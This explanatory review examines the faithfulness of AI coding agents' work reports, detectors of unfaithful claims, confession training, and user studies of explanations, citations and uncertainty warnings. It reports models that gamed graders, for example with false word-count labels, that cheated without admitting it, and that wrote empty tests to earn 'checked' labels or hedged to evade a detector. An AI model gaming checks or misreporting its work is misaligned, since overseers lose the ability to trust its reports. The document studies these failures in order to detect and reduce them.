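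Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector checks work reports without running the program. It gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the trajectory that came before it, along with guidance based on the kinds of unfaithful claim the researchers had found. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The baseline gave the same model the same report and trajectory, but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

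The published percentages imply roughly the following counts for the 2,356 claims in the test. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, of about 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded the next page only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the difference, which the baseline missed.

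About one flag in eleven was a false alarm, but that share would rise if agents made fewer unfaithful claims. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 17 unfaithful claims and 22 faithful ones in every thousand, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Programmers who kept finding that flagged claims were faithful might start ignoring the flags.

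FaithDetector should flag the claim about the last release, because the trajectory doesn't show the agent checking the version history. It would have no reason to flag "the tests now pass", which is true. In the case of the nightly copy, it would not flag the wrong diagnosis, because the record would support it. The published results may also slightly overstate the detector's performance, since Yang and colleagues wrote both its guidance and the labels they scored it against. They suggest running such a check before the agent delivers its report, but they have not yet tested this in ongoing work.

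### Models trained to report their own failures

The model in Rocchia's experiment had no special training in producing its record. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also earns the reward for honesty.

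Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even with a grader that the model can fool. If a task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, training will favour the trick. In the confession, a lie might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and easy to verify. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time, training will favour honesty in the confession.

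OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader accepted these false labels, much as a programmer might accept a false "checked". The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model reported nearly every failure in them.

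In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers. If it had broken its instructions in a quarter of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess about 18% of those violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Most of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits what a confession could add to a diagnosis. An assistant trained this way might well admit that it never ran the March report. But if it had wrongly concluded that the report calls the function at line 42, it wouldn't know there was a mistake to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly and still leave out problems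 they didn't think to ask about. A confession about following instructions would not necessarily identify which claims in a diagnosis were guesses.

Training models to report honestly seems to matter, because asking them is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. Barak and colleagues found that training made their model more likely to state outright that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. The trained model did worse on one test, which involved deliberately poor performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporting in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training those weights cannot change how the model does its job.

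### Checks run only to earn a label

If readers come to trust a "checked" label, developers will have a reason to train agents to earn it, even with checks that prove nothing. For example, an agent could test that the March report produces a total and attach the passing result to its diagnosis, backed by a genuine harness record.

Current agents seldom seem to do empty work, such as adding tests that pass whatever the program does or tests that never use the feature in question. *TensorBench* (2026) used two AI judges to look for such work in 1,393 runs by coding agents. Among runs with a settled verdict, the judges found it in 1.5% or less for five of the seven agents, and more often for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1. But nobody was rewarding these agents for labeling each claim, and the rates could rise with such a reward.

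Requiring each test to fail on the old code would rule out the test of the March total, though it would not have caught the faulty flush repair. Sion and April would go further and hide the verifier's tests from the agent that writes the program. That agent would receive only an example of a failing input, so it couldn't tailor its work to the tests.

Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. An agent could also avoid false claims by claiming very little. In the missing-day reply, it might mark all five claims as unverified, even the one about line 42, which it had read. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too heavily. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the faithful one should get full marks for reporting.

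## Do visible evidence and warnings help readers judge better?

A label marking a claim as checked or unchecked is worth showing only if it helps readers make better decisions. Nobody appears to have tested such labels on programmers reading bug diagnoses, but researchers have tested similar aids, including highlighted evidence, links to sources and warnings about uncertainty.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

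Explanations should help most when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. People chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit of being right. If checking a suggestion takes about as much effort as solving the maze, many will accept it unchecked.

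In one experiment, 340 people saw either a suggested exit from a maze or the same suggestion with a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. An exploratory analysis found that they also chose the right exit more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

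The researchers then gave another 170 people the path as a written list of steps, such as "left, left, up, right, down". The list described the same route as specifically as the highlighting did, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The detail helped only when people could check it against the maze at a glance. The comparison between groups is a little weaker than a fully randomised one, because the researchers recruited the group with written paths later.

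Fifteen more people saw paths that turned blue after going through a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. They saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They list 29 comparisons from published studies, including the maze study. In the five where the explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without the explanations. However,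 Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

They also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful. A path to the exit is just as easy to check even if the AI guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards.

### A line the reader can open

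The best argument for specific diagnoses is that they take less time to check. Suppose an assistant's diagnoses are wrong 20% of the time, and catching a wrong one before acting on it saves an hour. A check that exposes half of the wrong diagnoses then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes per diagnosis. If the assistant attributes the bug to "the date handling", the programmer might need 20 minutes to find the relevant code, so checking takes more time than it saves. If the assistant names line 42, the programmer can open it in a minute.

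The time saved depends on how many mistakes the check exposes. An assistant might nearly always describe lines of code accurately but draw the wrong conclusions from them. If opening the line exposed only one wrong diagnosis in 20, checking would save 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes.

A maze is also easier to check than a diagnosis. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Opening the file can show that a diagnosis is wrong, but it can't show that the diagnosis is right, because line 42 can match the assistant's description without causing the bug.

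Fok and Weld describe a variation on the maze that is closer to debugging. The task is to find the nearest of three exits, and the AI draws a path to one of them. They expect this to help very little, because people would still have to find the distance to the other two. They expect drawing the shortest path to each exit to help much more, but they have not tested either prediction.

The missing day could also have other causes. To help a programmer tell them apart, the assistant could write, "If line 42 is at fault, the noon sales on 31 March will be missing too. If it is a time-zone error, only late-evening sales will be missing." This is more specific than naming the line, and a programmer can check it by looking at one day's sales. Two-sided explanations, which include the case against an answer, also help readers consider the alternatives.

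### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations and source links. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They had help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

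ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those defending the wrong answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open them but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
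| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative figures mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on 308 judgements, so the margin of error on a change in discrimination is about ±10 points. The 16-point improvement with sources exceeds that margin, but the 6-point improvement with explanations could be due to chance.

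Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% after a bare answer to 28% when Theta was right and gave no sources.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%, but it also raised acceptance of correct ones. If Theta were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would make about 69 right decisions in 100 with both explanations and sources, 66 with explanations alone and 65 with sources alone. They would accept about 14 wrong answers with sources alone, 15 with both and 17 with explanations alone.

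Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When they opened a link, they accepted 82% of correct answers but still accepted 63% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted about 75% of each. Opening the links may not explain all of this difference, because the people who opened them may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on the question.

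Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which affected only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

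### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even irrelevant ones. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five numbered citations after each answer. The citations were either web pages found by searching for the answer's text or pages taken at random from other people's questions.

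Both kinds of citation raised trust, but random ones raised it less. Five citations raised it no more than one did. The evidence is weaker than about 3,000 ratings would normally provide, because the analysis comparing zero, one and five citations seems to treat the ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten.

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if someone moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. The researchers suggest that sceptical people were more likely to check. Seeing an irrelevant address may also have removed the trust that the citation had added, since checked answers with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73).

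These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Links gave people more confidence in both studies, but Kim and colleagues also measured decisions, and the links in their study led to useful pages. Ding and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

A file name and line number in a diagnosis could work like a citation. A programmer who opens the file may learn something from it, while one who doesn't may trust the diagnosis more just because it has a reference.

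### Notices that an answer lacks support

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied answers that an AI system builds from retrieved documents. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one poor, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then judged the same pair again with an explanation attached to each answer.

One type of explanation listed the passages that supported the answer, another linked each statement to its source, and the third described how much of the topic the answer covered. The poor answers instead had notices of what was missing, such as "The response has no traceable origin".

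Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations (28%) and 165 of 300 with them (55%). In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. They switched most often with links for individual statements (27 of 100), followed by lists of passages (23) and descriptions of coverage (19). However, the questions also differed between the three types of explanation.

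The notices were always true, and they effectively identified the worse answer. A worker who saw the same pair twice, the second time with one answer labelled as untraceable, could easily guess which choice the researchers expected. The study had only 21 workers, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. It shows that people can use accurate warnings, but it did not test whether they would notice inaccurate ones.

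Łajewska and Balog also report, based on the workers' comments, that specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were factual. One worker preferred an answer because it named practical resources. This evidence comes only from comments, and the researchers did not vary specificity separately.

### Explanations linked to the code

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to bug diagnosis. A static analysis tool looks for security vulnerabilities by applying fixed rules to code without running it, and some of its warnings are false alarms. The researchers' plugin, SAFE, uses a language model to explain these warnings.

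The earlier version of SAFE sent the model the warning and a short piece of code in a single request. In the new version, an AI agent has to look up the rule behind the warning and read the flagged code before it writes anything. Its explanation links to the lines where untrusted data enters the program and where it does harm, and a separate panel explains each step in between.

Twenty-four people used both versions on a Java web application, with the order and the warnings balanced between the versions. They had 15 minutes with each version to work through five warnings, deciding whether each was a real vulnerability and proposing a repair if so. Most completed only two or three.

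| | Earlier version | New version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | .011 |
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | .59 |
| Correct repairs proposed | 19% | 41% | .069 |
| Typical time per warning | 5.1 min | 4.7 min | .21 |

Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. With the new version, ratings of how well the explanations helped them decide what to do next rose by 0.67 points, while trust in the assessment rose by only 0.04. The 0.67-point increase just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .057), and the improvement in repairs just missed it even without correction. Because both measures improved, it is more plausible that the new version helped people act on the warnings.

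The study can't show that the links to the code were responsible, because the new version also had a different layout, a one-sentence summary and fixed headings. Participants mostly credited the way it organised the explanations. The earlier version already let people click through the steps the data took. In the new version, 11 of the 16 people with usage records jumped from a step to the code, 106 times in total.

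The researchers had expected trust to rise, but the flat rating was reasonable. About half of the warnings were false alarms, and the agent had to explain why the rule had fired without judging whether the warning was right. More trust across the board would have led people to accept more false alarms. In interviews, participants said that their trust depended on their own reading of the code, which the links helped them do quickly. Two said that the markings made the work easier but did not make the assessment more believable.

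However, a flat average trust rating doesn't show that people judged better. The average would have barely moved if the explanations had no effect on trust, or if they had raised trust by a point for real vulnerabilities and lowered it by a point for false alarms, which would have been a large improvement in judgment. Participants rated their trust once for each version, not for each warning, so the ratings can't distinguish these cases. The share of warnings judged correctly is a better guide, but with two or three decisions per person, a sizeable improvement could go undetected.

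### Checking in real conversations

People in an experiment know they are being studied, which may affect how much they check. In a small think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, people looked at the sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in their online experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Each exchange is an assistant's answer and the user's next message.

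In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The assistant's answer appeared to invoke an outside authority, with words such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of them, but included a web address in only 1.33%. A small audit found that about a third of the passages flagged as invoking an authority did not do so. Adjusting for this lowers the rate to about 21%, which is still 16 times the rate for web addresses.

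The records may also leave out links that users saw. Perplexity is built around citing sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address, so its links were probably lost in the export. The gap applies to the saved text, and users may have seen more sources on screen.

A language model classified each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. "Accepting" only means the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. The records don't show whether anyone clicked a link, searched the web or ran the code. A programmer who opened line 42, confirmed what it said and moved on to the next question would be counted as accepting the diagnosis.

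In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty and less likely to challenge them. This does not show that the uncertain wording caused the checking. Assistants probably express more uncertainty about hard problems, and users probably ask more questions about them, so uncertainty and checking would be correlated even if nobody noticed the wording. Biswas and Lin controlled for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, among other things, but not for how hard the problem was or whether the answer was right. Testing the effect of the wording would require showing comparable users the same answer with and without the uncertain wording.

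### Highlighting uncertain code

Developers of programming tools have also tried to warn readers by highlighting the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 30 programmers correcting code written by OpenAI's Codex. Codex predates ChatGPT, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem it identified remains.

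Some programmers saw code with the model's low-probability tokens highlighted, which gave no benefit over plain code. A token can have a low probability without being likely to be wrong. For example, a model may give a low probability to every possible name for a function because many names would work. In one case the highlights marked the function's name, but the error was a 1 that should have been −1.

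Other highlights marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. With these, participants finished faster and concentrated their edits on the highlighted code. But the researchers had calculated the likelihoods from corrections that nine other programmers made to the same code. The highlights therefore nearly revealed the answer, which no tool could do for a new bug.

Later researchers have tried to produce useful highlights without that advantage. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to estimate how likely each part of a generated program is to need changing. *HiLDe* (2025) describes an editor extension that highlights choices where an alternative would change what the code does, and explains those alternatives.

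Getting a good warning signal from the model itself is still hard. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that four open models often assigned similar probabilities to the tokens of wrong and correct programs. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty. Estimates from the quick methods, which run the model only once, were weakly related to whether the code was correct, and small models' own statements of confidence were unreliable. These results may not apply to the strongest current models.

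An assistant can also express uncertainty in words, and the HiLDe paper cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Such wording helps people tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones only if the assistant expresses more uncertainty when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant writes "I'm not sure" in 30 of 100 correct diagnoses and 40 of 100 wrong ones. A programmer who rejects every diagnosis with that phrase accepts 70 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so discrimination is only 10 points. If the phrase appeared in 10 correct diagnoses and 70 wrong ones, discrimination would be 60 points. Steyvers and colleagues found that stated certainty helped their participants only when it matched the model's internal probability.

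### Which displays improved discrimination

| Display | Trust or confidence | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone (Kim and colleagues) | Rose | No clear change |
| Relevant sources (Kim and colleagues) | Rose | Improved |
| Citations (Ding and colleagues) | Rose, even with random ones | Not measured |
| True notices of missing support (Łajewska and Balog) | Moved towards the better answer | Improved when comparing two answers |
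| Explanations linked to code (Johnson and colleagues) | No change | No clear change |

Highlighted paths in large mazes also helped people reject wrong suggestions, while written paths did not. The displays that helped gave people easy-to-use information that differed between right and wrong answers, such as a path going through a wall or a notice that an answer had no source. A fluent explanation or a numbered citation can look the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

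None of the displays that clearly helped readers tell correct answers from wrong ones concerned software. The nearest equivalent for a bug diagnosis would be a status message from the harness, such as "the monthly report was not run". The message would be accurate and quick to read, but it would appear beside correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. It would therefore help programmers tell them apart only if unchecked diagnoses were wrong more often than checked ones, or if it prompted the programmer to run the report.
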